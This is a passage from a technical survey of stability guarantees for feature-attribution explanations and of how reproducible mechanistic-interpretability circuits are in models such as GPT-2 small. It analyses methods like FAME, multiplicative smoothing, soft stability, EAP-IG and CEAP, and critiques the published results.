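| 0.3 to 0.6 | feature 1 |
| above 0.6 | both features |

Between 0.2 and 0.3, one tester could prove that feature 1 is enough and another could prove that feature 2 is. Both would be right, so a guarantee about the prediction doesn't make the explanation unique.

Checking a set exactly is slow for a neural network. FAME instead computes linear upper bounds on how far each rival class $i$ can get ahead of the predicted one. Let $b_i$ be the bound at the input itself (negative if the rival is behind), and $c_{ij}$ the most that feature $j$ can add to it. FAME can let a whole group of features vary if

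$$b_i+\sum_{j\,\in\,\text{group}}c_{ij}\le 0\quad\text{for every rival class } i.$$

The sum matters because two features can each be safe to vary alone but not together. In the example with $\epsilon=0.25$, $b$ is −0.3 and the contributions are 0.25 and 0.125. Either contribution alone leaves the total below zero, but together they raise it to 0.075. FAME frees the features that use the least margin, computes tighter bounds for the rest, and repeats. At the end it tests the remaining features individually. The bounds are conservative, so the guarantee holds for the real network, but the set may include features that an exact method would drop.

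Boumazouza and colleagues compared FAME with VERIX+, an older method that uses an exact solver. They set $\epsilon$ to 0.05 for handwritten digits and 0.01 for traffic signs, and left out images on which no change within $\epsilon$ could alter the class.

| Network | VERIX+: features, seconds | FAME: features, seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Digits, fully connected | 280, 13.9 | 225, 8.8 |
| Digits, convolutional | 160, 56.7 | 122, 5.6 |
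| Traffic signs, fully connected | 313, 56.2 | 333, 5.3 |
| Traffic signs, convolutional | 338, 185.0 | 322, 7.4 |

FAME was faster on all four networks and found smaller sets on three. When VERIX+ refined FAME's sets for the digits, it removed less than one feature on average for the fully connected network and about nine for the convolutional one, so the approximate bounds had left few unnecessary features in those sets. For the fully connected traffic-sign network, the sets averaged 243 features after a single round of freeing but 333 after refinement, although further rounds should only free more features. The two averages may cover different images.

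An explanation made up of 225 pixels is hard for a person to use as a reason. The guarantee holds only if the digit's other 559 pixels change by no more than a twentieth of the range from black to white, so it doesn't show that the network would still recognise the digit if a tester masked those pixels.

ViTaX, the method in *Towards Verified and Targeted Explanations through Formal Methods* (Wang, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues, 2026), does the reverse, letting the selected features vary within $\epsilon$ and holding all the others fixed. The user names one dangerous alternative class, because mistaking a stop sign for a 60 km/h sign, for example, is worse than mistaking it for a "no passing" sign. ViTaX ranks the features by how strongly they affect a switch to that class, then uses binary search to find the longest run of top-ranked features that can vary together without the named class's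 score reaching the predicted class's score. In the paper's worked example, the top five of 16 features can vary, but not the top six.

Wang and colleagues describe the result as a guarantee that the original classification persists. Their definition only requires the original class to stay ahead of the named one, so the model could still reclassify a stop sign as "no passing" and satisfy the definition.

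### Certifying a smoothed model

A proof over a small ball doesn't cover hiding or revealing whole features. *Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions with Multiplicative Smoothing* (Xue, Alur and Wong, 2023) describes a vision transformer that recognises a goldfish from the quarter of the image that SHAP ranks highest, but predicts "axolotl" when one more patch is revealed. Xue and colleagues want to guarantee that adding any $r$ features to an explanation leaves the prediction unchanged. *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions* (Jin, Xue and colleagues, 2025) calls this property hard stability at radius $r$.

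Proving it directly for a large network is usually impractical, so Xue and colleagues construct a new classifier for which the proof is easy. They mask the input at random many times, keeping each feature with probability $\lambda$, and average the original classifier's outputs:

$$f(x)=\mathbb E_s\,[h(x\odot s)],\qquad \Pr[s_i=1]=\lambda.$$

Here $h$ is the original classifier, $s$ is a random list of zeros and ones, and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. Revealing one more feature changes the input to $h$ in only a share $\lambda$ of the masks. A class probability can change by at most 1 in those masks, so the average changes by at most $\lambda$. After $r$ additions, the leading class has lost at most $r\lambda$ and the runner-up has gained at most $r\lambda$. The leader therefore stays in front up to a radius of

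$$r=\frac{g_A-g_B}{2\lambda},$$

where $g_A$ and $g_B$ are the two highest class probabilities when only the explanation is visible.

The gap between two probabilities is at most 1, so $\lambda$ must be 0.5 or lower to certify even one added feature. With $\lambda=0.25$, at most two can be certified. The argument doesn't require the entries of $s$ to be independent, and Xue and colleagues use this to reduce the computation. They give each feature a fixed offset, add one shared random shift to all the offsets, and keep the features whose shifted offsets fall inside a window of width $\lambda$. This produces only 64 different masks, so 64 runs of the original classifier give the exact average.

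The guarantee applies to the smoothed classifier $f$, not to the original classifier $h$. Suppose $h$ gives "bird" a probability of 1 when one background patch is hidden and "plane" a probability of 1 when it is visible. With $\lambda=0.25$, $f$ gives "bird" a probability of 1 before a tester reveals that patch and 0.75 afterwards. The prediction of $f$ is hard-stable at radius 2, but the prediction of $h$ changes as soon as the patch appears. A company therefore can't use the certificate to defend a decision that $h$ made.

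In experiments on 2,000 ImageNet photographs, Xue and colleagues certified larger radii for removing unselected features from the full image than for adding features to the explanation. The explanation covers 16 of 64 patches, so with $\lambda=0.25$ the original classifier receives an average of four patches at a time and is often unsure. In a separate test, adversarial attacks often failed to change the prediction until they had altered up to half of the patches. Xue and colleagues take this as a sign that the certificates are conservative. A failed attack doesn't prove that no other attack of the same size would succeed, so the true radius lies between the certified radius and the size of the smallest successful attack found.

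Smoothing also lowers accuracy. An earlier draft of *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions* reports that a vision transformer's accuracy on ImageNet photographs fell from 89.3% to 80.9% with $\lambda=0.5$ and to 66.3% with $\lambda=0.25$. At the same settings, the accuracy of RoBERTa, a language model used to classify tweets into four emotions, fell from 83.4% to 72.7% and 39.8%. With $\lambda=0.25$, the certificate covers at most two added tokens (words or parts of words).

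### Allowing a few exceptions

Jin and colleagues keep the original classifier and settle for a weaker claim. Let $\alpha$ be a list of zeros and ones that marks the selected features. The tester may reveal up to $r$ more:

$$\Delta_r(\alpha)=\{\alpha'\in\{0,1\}^n:\ \alpha'\ge\alpha,\ |\alpha'-\alpha|\le r\}.$$

The stability rate is the probability that the prediction survives when every $\alpha'$ in this set is equally likely:

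$$\tau_r=\Pr_{\alpha'\sim\Delta_r(\alpha)}\big[\text{class } f(x\odot\alpha')=\text{class } f(x\odot\alpha)\big].$$

Features that remain hidden are set to zero. Hard stability at radius $r$ means $\tau_r=1$, and Jin and colleagues call the more general, graded property soft stability.

To estimate the rate, they draw $N$ lists from $\Delta_r(\alpha)$, run the classifier on each, and take the share $\hat\tau_r$ that keeps the prediction. Each draw is an independent yes-or-no trial, so Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance of a large error $\eta$:

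$$\Pr\big[|\hat\tau_r-\tau_r|>\eta\big]\le 2e^{-2N\eta^2}.$$

For a confidence of $1-\delta$, the right-hand side must be at most $\delta$, which requires $N\ge\ln(2/\delta)/(2\eta^2)$. A simpler argument applies if no draw changes the prediction. If more than a share $\eta$ of the additions changed the prediction, the probability that all $N$ draws leave it unchanged would be at most $(1-\eta)^N$. Keeping this probability at most $\delta$ requires $N\ge\ln\delta/\ln(1-\eta)$.

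| Claim, at 90% confidence | Draws needed |
|---|---|
| The estimate is within 0.1 of the true rate | 150 |
| The estimate is within 0.05 | 600 |
| The estimate is within 0.01 | 14,979 |
| No draw failed, so at most 10% of additions fail | 22 |
| No draw failed, so at most 1% of additions fail | 230 |

These numbers don't depend on the model or its number of features, but they apply to only one explanation. To be 90% confident in all 2,000 estimates at once, a tester would need 530 draws per explanation instead of 150.

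In the draft's worked example, a classifier still predicts "cardoon" in 96.7% of 150 draws that add up to four patches. By Hoeffding's inequality, the true rate could be anywhere from 86.7% to 100%. This range is wider than necessary when failures are rare, and an exact binomial calculation narrows it to about 93 to 99%.

Jin and colleagues present the no-failure result as a certificate of hard stability, but with 22 draws, one addition in ten could still change the prediction. Their images have 196 patches, of which the explanation selects 49. There are about 553 million ways to reveal up to five of the other 147, so about 55 million of them could change the prediction. If one particular patch changes the prediction whenever it is visible, the explanation isn't hard-stable even at radius 1. But a draw from $\Delta_5$ contains that patch only 3.4% of the time, so all 22 draws miss it 47%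 of the time.

For small radii, a tester can establish true hard stability by trying every addition. Radius 1 takes 147 predictions, slightly fewer than the 150 random draws, and radius 2 takes 10,878. Testing every addition is practical for a few important decisions, and it gives a worst-case guarantee for the original classifier with no loss of accuracy. Smoothing with $\lambda=0.25$ can't certify a radius larger than 2.

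### What "up to five" means

Drawing uniformly from all additions of up to five features might suggest a mixture of small and large additions. In fact there are far more large ones. With 100 unselected features, the number of ways to add exactly $k$ is $\binom{100}{k}$, so the probability of adding exactly five is

$$\frac{\binom{100}{5}}{\sum_{k=0}^{5}\binom{100}{k}}=\frac{75{,}287{,}520}{79{,}375{,}496}\approx 95\%.$$

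Almost all the other draws add four features, and only about one draw in 794,000 adds a single feature. An explanation could therefore have a stability rate close to 100% at radius 5 even if adding any one feature on its own changes the prediction, provided that the prediction returns to the original once five are added.

Jin and colleagues mention that a tester can avoid this by estimating a separate rate for adding exactly one feature, exactly two, and so on, and reporting the lowest. For 90% confidence in all five estimates, each needs 231 draws, or 1,155 in total. For single-feature additions, the tester could instead check all 100 possibilities.

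The opposite problem appears at large radii. Jin and colleagues point out that adding 100 patches affects more than half of the 196 in an image. But a uniform draw at radius 100 typically adds about 74 patches and almost never adds 100, because most subsets of the 147 unselected patches contain about half of them. Fewer than 0.3% of all subsets contain more than 90 patches, so the stability rate can hardly change beyond a radius of 90, and a flat curve there doesn't mean that the prediction withstands larger additions.

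### Results for images and text

Jin and colleagues tested a vision transformer and two ResNets on 2,000 photographs, and RoBERTa on 10,653 tweets. They took the top quarter of features from each of four explainers: LIME, SHAP, Integrated Gradients and MFABA, a newer gradient-based explainer. A random selection of features served as a control. On images, LIME and SHAP had the highest stability rates, and all four explainers did better than the random selection. On text, the differences between explainers were less clear.

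The sampled guarantees reached much larger radii than the smoothing certificates, up to a hundred times larger in the draft. This comparison favours sampling because its guarantees cover only most additions, for the original classifier, whereas smoothing covers every addition, for a less accurate classifier. On RoBERTa, the smoothing certificates were sometimes competitive at small radii, but only with $\lambda=0.125$, which hides seven tokens in eight.

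A high stability rate also doesn't show that the explanation supports the right prediction. The definition compares the prediction from the selected features with the prediction after more features are added, and neither has to match the prediction for the full input. Suppose a classifier answers "no tumour" for almost any image that is mostly blank. An explanation consisting of irrelevant background patches would then be very stable, even if the classifier answers "tumour" for the whole image. Xue and colleagues treat agreement with the full input as a separate property, which they call consistency. They also note that selecting every feature gives perfect stability, so testers should compare explanations of the same size.

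Although sampling doesn't require smoothing, Jin and colleagues found that mild smoothing, with $\lambda$ of at least 0.5, generally raised the stability rate. The ResNets gained most, and RoBERTa gained more than the vision transformer. To explain this, they write the classifier's output as a sum of terms, one for each set $T$ of features. A term counts only when every feature in its set is visible. Smoothing multiplies each term by $\lambda^{|T|}$, so the terms for larger sets shrink the most. From this they derive a lower bound on the stability rate and show that smoothing multiplies the gap between that bound and 1 by $\lambda$.

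The printed proof includes terms made up entirely of added features but mistakenly omits terms that combine added features with selected ones. For example, if a classifier outputs 1 only when features 1 and 2 are both visible, and an explanation selects feature 1, adding feature 2 changes the output from 0 to 1, but the printed formula gives a change of zero. Including the missing terms weakens the limit, but the factor of $\lambda$ remains because smoothing shrinks those terms by at least as much.

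The theorem also assumes that smoothing leaves the distance to the decision boundary unchanged. If a classifier adds up a contribution from each visible feature and checks whether the total is positive, smoothing multiplies both the total and every change to it by $\lambda$, so the decisions and the stability rate stay the same.

### Guarantees from an average

Hoeffding's inequality can also turn an observed drift into a guarantee, if the distance between explanations has an upper limit. In Popoola and Sheppard's fairness test, it can't exceed 2. Suppose 50 draws give an average drift of 0.05. At 90% confidence, the true average is then at most

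$$0.05+2\sqrt{\frac{\ln 10}{2\times 50}}\approx 0.35.$$

Even if the true average distance were 0.35, 35% of the changes could move the explanation by a full unit. Many distances, including those between raw gradients, have no upper limit, so this method gives no guarantee for them.

A bound that allows exceptions isn't always tighter than a worst-case bound. Zhou, Aleshina and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing Non-Adversarial Robustness in Large Language Models*, study how random changes to a prompt, such as typing errors, affect a language model's output. They assume that each of $n$ numbers inside the model changes by at most $c$, and that an output moves by at most $\gamma$ times the distance. With the chosen confidence $1-\phi$, the output for each of $m$ prompts then stays within

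$$C+c\gamma\sqrt{2n\ln(2m/\phi)}$$

of its original value, where $C$ limits the average shift. But if $\gamma$ refers to ordinary Euclidean distance, the output can never move by more than $c\gamma\sqrt n$. For 200 prompts and 90% confidence, the probabilistic bound is about four times as large, even before adding $C$. Zhou and colleagues also give a bound based on the variance of the output, which doesn't need $\gamma$.

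### From one distribution to another

A guarantee for one distribution of changes sometimes also gives a limit for another. Let $P$ be the distribution the tester used, $Q$ the one that matters in practice, and $B$ the set of changes that alter the prediction. The probability of $B$ can't differ between the two distributions by more than their total variation, $\mathrm{TV}(P,Q)$, so

$$Q(B)\le P(B)+\mathrm{TV}(P,Q).$$

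Another limit applies if $Q$ is never more than $M$ times as dense as $P$. If $p$ and $q$ are the two densities, then

$$Q(B)=\int_B q\;\le\; M\int_B p\;=\;M\,P(B).$$

With $M=20$, a failure rate of 1% can rise to at most 20%. The earlier example with 100 unselected features is such a case. The table starts from a true failure rate of 1% when the tester adds up to five features.

| New distribution | Limit from total variation | $M$ | Limit from density ratio |
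|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly five | 6.2% | 1.05 | 1.05% |
| Exactly four | 96% | 20.2 | 20% |
| Exactly one | no useful limit | about 794,000 | no useful limit |

If every failure happens when the tester adds exactly four features, the failure rate for those additions is in fact 20%. To use these limits, a tester also has to establish an upper bound on the original failure rate by sampling. The 22 draws that show at most 10% fail are no help when $M=20$, because the resulting limit is 20 times 10%, or 200%.

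Total variation gives the better limit when the new distribution includes a few changes the tester never drew. If 98% of the new changes follow the old distribution and 2% are of an entirely new kind, no finite $M$ exists, but the total variation is 0.02, so a failure rate of 1% can rise to at most 3%.

Even two strengths of the same noise can be too far apart for either formula to give a useful limit. On the colour image from earlier, Gaussian noise has a length of about 58 with $\sigma=0.15$ and about 39 with $\sigma=0.1$. In both cases the length varies by only around 0.1, so the two distributions hardly overlap. A test with the stronger noise therefore doesn't prove that the weaker noise does less harm. That may be a reasonable expectation, but it is an assumption about the model.

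Gaussian noise and masking with a fixed value don't overlap. Masking either sets a feature to its fill-in value or leaves it unchanged, and noise has zero probability of doing either. The total variation distance between them is therefore 1, and no finite $M$ exists. The same is true when fill-in values are drawn from data, as long as at least one feature stays visible, because noise has zero probability of leaving that feature unchanged.

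The two-feature model shows that passing either test doesn't imply passing the other. At (1, 1), with a threshold of 1.2, noise with $\sigma=0.05$ changes the decision about once in 25 million draws, but masking feature 2 with zero always changes it. If the threshold is 1.45 and the fill-in value is 0.99, masking feature 2 never changes the decision, but the same noise changes it in 19% of draws.

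A tester who needs one guarantee for both noise and masking can draw half the changes from each. The combined failure rate is then the average of the two separate rates, so if it is 1%, each separate rate is at most 2%. Testing noise and masking separately would also show which kind of change caused the failures.

A worst-case guarantee holds for any distribution that stays inside the set of changes it covers. If a distribution sometimes leaves the set, the failure rate is at most the probability of leaving. In the FAME example with 559 free pixels and $\epsilon=0.05$, Gaussian noise on those pixels with $\sigma=0.01$ stays inside the set in 99.97% of draws, so at most 0.03% of draws can change the prediction. With $\sigma=0.05$, some pixel is practically certain to move too far, so the proof gives no useful limit on the failure rate.

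### What a run of unchanged refits shows

The argument for draws with no failures also applies to retraining. Suppose an analyst retrains a model 20 times, and the top-ranked feature never differs from that of the model in use. If a refit changes the top feature with probability $p$, all 20 agree with the original with probability $(1-p)^{20}$. This falls to 5% when

$$p=1-0.05^{1/20}\approx 0.139.$$

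At 95% confidence, up to 13.9% of refits could therefore still change the top feature. Lowering this limit below 5% takes 59 refits without a change, and lowering it below 1% takes 299. With 200 refits, the number Bogaert and colleagues trained, the limit would be 1.5% if none changed the top feature.

The 20 refits form 190 pairs, but counting these as 190 independent tests would exaggerate the evidence because each model appears in 19 pairs. To put an upper bound on how often two new refits would disagree, the analyst can instead divide the 20 models into ten separate pairs. If the models agree in all ten, up to 25.9% of new pairs could still disagree.

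These limits apply only to refits drawn in the same way. In the least-squares example, refitting with new seeds would pass this test every time, even though fresh samples reverse the order 36% of the time. Bootstrap refits can also mislead. In the earlier case where only about 8% of resamples reverse the order, 20 resamples would all agree about 19% of the time. The limit of 13.9% is then correct for further resamples of the same 100 points but far below the 36% for new data.

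If the analyst did use fresh samples, total variation distance can bound the effect of a small shift in the population. Suppose the distributions of a single record in the old and new populations are a total variation distance $t$ apart. We can then draw one record from each so that the two are identical with probability $1-t$. Two datasets of $n$ records drawn this way are identical with probability $(1-t)^n$, and with the same seed they produce the same model. The failure rate can therefore rise by at most $1-(1-t)^n$.

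With $t=0.001$ and 100 records, the increase is at most 9.5 percentage points, which raises the limit from 13.9% to 23.4%. With 10,000 records, the datasets almost certainly differ in at least one record, so the formula gives no useful limit, even though each record matters less. The analyst would then have to refit on data from the new population.

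## Stability tests for circuits inside a network

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to identify which parts of a network produce a behaviour, rather than scoring the parts of an input. Their explanation is often a circuit, a small set of the network's components and connections thought to produce the behaviour. A circuit usually has to explain a behaviour across many inputs, so researchers test whether they find the same circuit after changing the example prompts, the search settings or the network itself.

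### From two prompts to a circuit

Much of this research uses GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. It has 144 attention heads, which move information between words, and 12 layers called MLPs, which process each word's position separately. The model has 32,491 connections, or edges, counting every route by which one component's output can reach another.

Suppose a researcher wants to know how the model chooses the verb after "The key near the door". The search for a circuit goes like this:

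1. Run the model on this clean prompt and record how strongly it favours singular verbs over plural ones.
2. Run it on a corrupted prompt, "The keys near the door", and record the activation (the numerical output) of every component.
3. Run the clean prompt again, but on one edge swap in the activation from the corrupted run. The change in the model's preference is the edge's score.
4. Repeat this for every edge and for many pairs of prompts, average the scores, and keep the edges with the largest averages, ignoring signs.

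If $Y(x, m)$ is the preference on prompt $x$ when the edge carries activation $m$, and $M_e(x)$ is the activation that edge $e$ carries on prompt $x$, the score is

$$S(e, x, x_{\text{corr}}) = Y\big(x, M_e(x_{\text{corr}})\big) - Y\big(x, M_e(x)\big).$$

Computing this exactly takes two runs per edge and prompt, or about 6.5 million runs for 100 prompts. Researchers therefore often use edge attribution patching (EAP), which multiplies the difference between the two activations by the gradient of the output. EAP scores all the edges with two forward runs and one backward run per pair of prompts. A more accurate version, EAP-IG, averages the gradient over many steps between the two prompts, much as Integrated Gradients does.

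The researcher checks a finished circuit by running each clean prompt while holding every edge outside the circuit at its corrupted value. The circuit error is the share of prompts on which this changes the model's prediction.

### The corruption is part of the score

An edge that carries the same activation on both prompts scores exactly zero, even if the model relies on it. If the corrupted prompt is "The keys near the door", an edge that carries only the number of doors scores zero, and if it is "The key near the doors", an edge that carries only the number of keys does. The two searches can return different circuits, and both can be right, because the first measures the effect of changing the number of keys and the second measures the effect of changing the number of doors.

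Noise plays a different role in a circuit test than in a test of a finished explanation. Some researchers create the corrupted prompt by adding Gaussian noise to the vectors that represent the words, so changing the noise changes what the score measures.

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, tried nine noise amplitudes between 0.01 and 5 on GPT-2 small. They measured the overlap between circuits with the Jaccard index of their edges. The spread of this overlap, relative to its mean, peaked at an amplitude of about 0.2. They conclude that the important components depend on the strength of the noise. The peak alone doesn't establish this, because a high relative spread can come from a low average overlap or from a few unusual circuits. Comparing the circuits found at 0.02 with those found at 2 would be a better test of that conclusion.

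Very weak noise also causes a problem, because the score is then almost proportional to the noise. A noise vector and its opposite give scores that nearly cancel, so the average may depend mainly on which vectors the researcher drew.

### Drawing the prompts again

Méloux and colleagues also tested what happens when the corruption method stays the same and the prompts change. They used GPT-2 small, Llama-3.2-1B (a newer model from Meta with about a billion parameters) and a version of Llama trained to follow instructions. The three tasks are standard in this field:

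- Indirect object identification: after "Anna and Ben went to the park. Ben gave a ball to", the model should answer "Anna".
- Subject-verb agreement, as in the example with the key.
- Greater-than: after "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", the model should complete a later year.

They drew 100 bootstrap datasets for each combination of model and task and used EAP-IG to find a circuit for each dataset. The mean Jaccard index between circuits was 0.561, so two circuits of equal size would share about 72% of their edges. The mean circuit error was 0.440, meaning that circuits changed the prediction on 44% of prompts on average. Circuits from newly generated datasets and from reworded prompts overlapped more than those from bootstrap datasets.

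These averages cover eight of the nine combinations for the bootstrap and for new datasets, but only five for rewording, none of which involve subject-verb agreement. The last two columns of the table use only the five shared combinations.

| What changes | Overlap, published | Circuit error, published | Overlap, shared cases | Circuit error, shared cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap resample | 0.561 | 0.440 | 0.43 | 0.38 |
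| New dataset | 0.790 | 0.300 | 0.75 | 0.16 |
| Reworded prompts | 0.799 | 0.150 | 0.80 | 0.15 |

On the shared cases, rewording gives almost the same circuit error as new data, rather than half as much. The bootstrap looks even worse than in the published average. One of its eight entries, GPT-2 small on subject-verb agreement, is also suspect. All the circuits were identical and their output probabilities supposedly matched the full model's exactly, yet the circuits changed the prediction on 8% of prompts. Without this entry, the mean bootstrap overlap falls to 0.50.

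Méloux and colleagues interpret the gap between the bootstrap and new-dataset results as a sign that the mechanism is fairly robust to shifts in the prompts, while individual edges fluctuate with sampling noise. But new datasets contain sampling noise too, and for simple averages such as these edge scores, bootstrap resamples and new datasets of the same size should vary about equally. The original prompts were therefore probably fewer than the new ones or different in kind. The circuit error also suggests this, since for Llama-3.2-1B on indirect objects it was 0.66 with bootstrap samples and 0.15 with new datasets.

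This also weakens their conclusion that circuits in larger models are less stable. On the indirect-object task, the bootstrap overlap was 0.67 for GPT-2 small and 0.39 for Llama-3.2-1B, but with new datasets the overlaps were nearly equal, at 0.88 and 0.86.

### Why small errors change the circuit

On GPT-2 small, Méloux and colleagues computed exact scores for every edge and prompt. An edge's score typically varied between prompts by about half its mean. With EAP, which approximates these scores, the variation often exceeded the mean, so the approximation itself adds noise.

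Averaging removes much of this variation between prompts. If the standard deviation is half the mean, an average over 100 prompts has a standard error of 5% of the mean. But the search ends by applying a cut-off to the scores, so even a small error can change which edges are in the circuit. For example, if there is room for one more edge and two candidates have true scores of 0.50 and 0.49, independent errors of 5% will make the weaker edge score higher in about 39% of samples. Among 32,491 edges, many are likely to lie near the cut-off.

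The strongest edges may be much more stable than the rest. Méloux and colleagues collected 330 circuits for the greater-than task on GPT-2 small while changing many settings at once, and only 464 distinct edges appeared across them. Their list of the most frequent edges has four in more than 80% of the circuits (they report seven in the accompanying text). The Jaccard index counts every edge equally, so losing the strongest edge lowers it as much as losing the weakest. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that a weighted measure might reveal a stable core.

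They tentatively advise calling a circuit stable only if its mean overlap exceeds 0.8 across at least 100 bootstrap resamples. Of the eight combinations they report, only the suspect one passes.

### Mixed templates and better scores

Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) reply in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* that some of the instability has identifiable causes. They propose a new scoring method, CEAP, to reduce the variation between samples of similar prompts. CEAP doesn't remove the variation between differently worded prompts, which they explain separately.

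CEAP corrects a flaw in how EAP-IG averages. Both methods move from the corrupted prompt to the clean one in $K$ small steps. If $a_k$ is an activation after $k$ steps and $g_k$ the gradient of the output with respect to it, the two scores are

$$\text{EAP-IG}=\sum_{k=0}^{K-1} g_k\,\frac{a_K-a_0}{K},\qquad \text{CEAP}=\sum_{k=0}^{K-1} g_k\,(a_{k+1}-a_k).$$

EAP-IG treats the activation as if it moved equally far in every step, while CEAP uses the distance it really moved. In an example from their proof, an activation rises by 1/3, then by 1, then by 1/3, while the gradient is 1, 0 and 1. The output therefore changes by 2/3, and this is the CEAP score. EAP-IG uses the average step of 5/9 throughout and gives 10/9. A second edge that changes the output by 1 scores 1 under both methods, so EAP-IG ranks the weaker edge first. (The printed proof gives both EAP-IG scores as three times these values,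 which doesn't affect the ranking.)

Wu and colleagues prove that CEAP always ranks edges correctly when their effects simply add up. Real networks combine effects in more complicated ways, so Wu's team also tested it on four models with 124 million to 2.8 billion parameters. For each task, they drew four sets of 1,000 prompts from about 10,000 and compared the resulting circuits separately for each sentence template. CEAP's circuits overlapped with one another about as much as EAP-IG's did, and often more. The paper plots this overlap for each template and circuit size but gives no overall figure for the gain, and four samples give only six pairs per point. CEAP's circuits weren't consistently better at reproducing the model's behaviour.

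Treating templates separately can reduce the variation. Suppose half the prompts follow template A and half follow template B. One edge scores 1 on A and 0 on B, another scores the reverse, and the circuit has room for only one of them. In a resample of 100 prompts, the first edge is selected if 52 come from A, and the second if only 48 do. A tester can avoid this by drawing a fixed number of prompts from each template or by searching for a separate circuit for each.

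Mixed templates probably don't explain all of Méloux and colleagues' results. The greater-than task normally uses a single template, and Wu and colleagues describe it that way. Yet its bootstrap overlaps were among the lowest, at 0.42 for Llama-3.2-1B and 0.33 for its instruction-trained version.

To study rewording, Wu and colleagues found a separate circuit for each of 1,000 prompts. On subject-verb agreement in GPT-2 small, the templates fell into two groups. Circuits within a group overlapped substantially, but circuits from different groups shared almost no edges. In one pair of prompts from different templates, the circuits had 712 and 754 edges and a Jaccard index of 0.126. When they used the first prompt's circuit on the second prompt, the model's preference shifted from 0.12 for the correct verb form to 0.22 for the wrong one.

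This seems to conflict with the overlap of 0.80 that Méloux and colleagues found for reworded prompts, but their circuits come from averages over whole datasets. If two datasets contain similar mixtures of wordings, their average circuits can look alike even when each wording uses its own circuit.

Circuits from different templates also differ only partly. Wu and colleagues tested 12 small models trained on computer code, with circuits that contained about 5.2% of all edges. The average overlap between circuits from different templates ranged from 0.21 to 0.38 on a task about closing quotation marks, and from 0.32 to 0.45 on a task about "else" and "elif". Both ranges are well above the overlap of about 0.03 expected between two random selections of this size.

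Some of these models were trained to have mostly zero weights, which earlier work had found to make circuits smaller. Wu and colleagues hoped this might also make the models use the same circuit for different templates. Circuits for different templates did overlap more as the models became sparser, but so did circuits for different tasks. The sparser models may have reused more of their components for everything. Wu and colleagues conclude that a complete circuit for a task may be unattainable, because people can phrase a task in endless ways. This conclusion goes further than the experiments, which show that known templates can have different circuits but not how many distinct circuits a task needs.

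They also warn against comparing circuits by how well they perform on individual prompts. If the full model's preference changes by $Q_G$ between the corrupted and clean prompts, and the circuit's by $Q_{G'}$, the usual score is

$$U = \left|1-\frac{Q_{G'}}{Q_G}\right|.$$

Suppose the model's preference changes by 0.01 and the circuit's by 0.05. The difference is 0.04, but $U$ is 4. If the changes are 1.0 and 0.8, the difference is five times as large, but $U$ is 0.2. On one prompt, $U$ was 0.27 with 31 edges and rose to about 80 when the circuit grew. A tester should therefore report the difference as well as $U$, particularly on prompts where the model's preference hardly changes.

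### Different analysts, different settings

Two researchers using the same prompts can still choose different settings. Méloux and colleagues tried seven configurations on the instruction-trained Llama model. On the greater-than task, one circuit's overlap with the median circuit was only 0.086. On the indirect-object task, the circuits had 3 to 12 edges and changed the prediction on at least 69% of prompts. Some of the disagreement between circuits may arise because they are too small to explain the behaviour.

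*Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) examined settings on a much larger scale, but with one model (GPT-2 small) and one task (identifying indirect objects). Mahale published the analysis plan before running the main experiment. The study combined seven kinds of choice, with every option taken from published software. One discovery method crashed every time, which left 15,840 combinations. A fixed rule turned each circuit into a short claim, like one a company might make in technical documentation, about its size and whether it lies mainly in the early, middle or late layers.

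Of the 15,840 combinations, 7,561 produced a claim, and 73.2% of the pairs of claims disagreed. With nine different claims, the maximum possible was about 89%. The most common claim, a large circuit in the early layers, made up 41.1% of the total, and the next, a small circuit in the late layers, made up 28.5%.

The table shows how often claims still disagree when the two analysts share one choice.

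| What the analysts share | Share of pairs that disagree | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing in particular | 0.7316 | |
| Evaluation metric | 0.5939 | 0.1377 |
| Replacement for an activation | 0.7014 | 0.0302 |
| Discovery method | 0.7018 | 0.0298 |
| Size threshold | 0.7070 | 0.0246 |
| Corruption | 0.7092 | 0.0224 |
| Prompt wording | 0.7232 | 0.0084 |
| Seed | 0.7307 | 0.0009 |

The seed only determines which prompts the search uses. Sharing it removes almost none of the disagreement, so a test that varied only the seed would probably miss nearly all of it. The table doesn't quite prove this, because the settings can interact. Suppose two settings have two options each, and the claim is "early" when the options match and "late" when they don't. Half of the pairs that share one setting still disagree, although changing that setting alone always reverses the claim.

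The corruption may be a real case of this. Sharing it removes only 0.0224, but Mahale attributes 78.8% of the variation in circuit size to particular combinations of corruption and replacement method. Size in turn matters more than anything in the table. Among circuits with the same number of edges, the disagreement falls from 73.2% to 27.5%. Also leaving size out of the claim lowers it only slightly more, to 27.1%. Mahale lists this as a main caveat, since size is a result of the analysis, not a setting that analysts could agree on.

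The 27.5% figure includes all 2,692 circuits with 5,000 or 10,000 edges, which gave the same claim. Random circuits of those sizes gave it too, because a circuit that large touches nearly every component. Mahale's figures for each size give a rate of about 45% among smaller circuits of equal size, compared with 70% for random circuits. The search does find some structure, but two analysts would still often disagree about where it is.

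Size also partly explains why the median pair of circuits shares only 4% of its edges. A 10-edge circuit that lies within a 10,000-edge circuit has a Jaccard index of 0.001 with it. About 18% of all pairs combine these two sizes, so they count as almost disjoint even if their most important edges are identical.

A second caveat is that 52.3% of combinations produced no circuit. Nearly every search succeeded with comprehensiveness, a metric based on how much the output changes without the circuit, but 77.9% failed with sufficiency, which is based on how well the circuit works alone. As a result, 52% of the claims come from searches using comprehensiveness instead of the planned 25%, and a different balance of metrics could change the disagreement rate. Counting "no circuit" as another possible claim would lower that rate only to about 67%.

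Different circuits might carry out the same computation, in which case the choice between them would hardly matter. To test this objection, Mahale checked whether pairs of circuits answered the same prompts correctly. They agreed on 60% of prompts, almost exactly the rate expected by chance given their accuracy. The seed changes which prompts the search uses, so this result is evidence against the objection only if both circuits in a pair were tested on the same prompts. Mahale had planned but not yet run a replication on a second model, Pythia-160m.

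### Certified Circuits

Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, modify the search to make its result less sensitive to the examples. Their method works with any algorithm that takes a set of examples and returns a circuit:

1. Delete each example at random with probability $p$, and run the algorithm on those that remain.
2. Repeat this 1,000 times and count how often each component appears.
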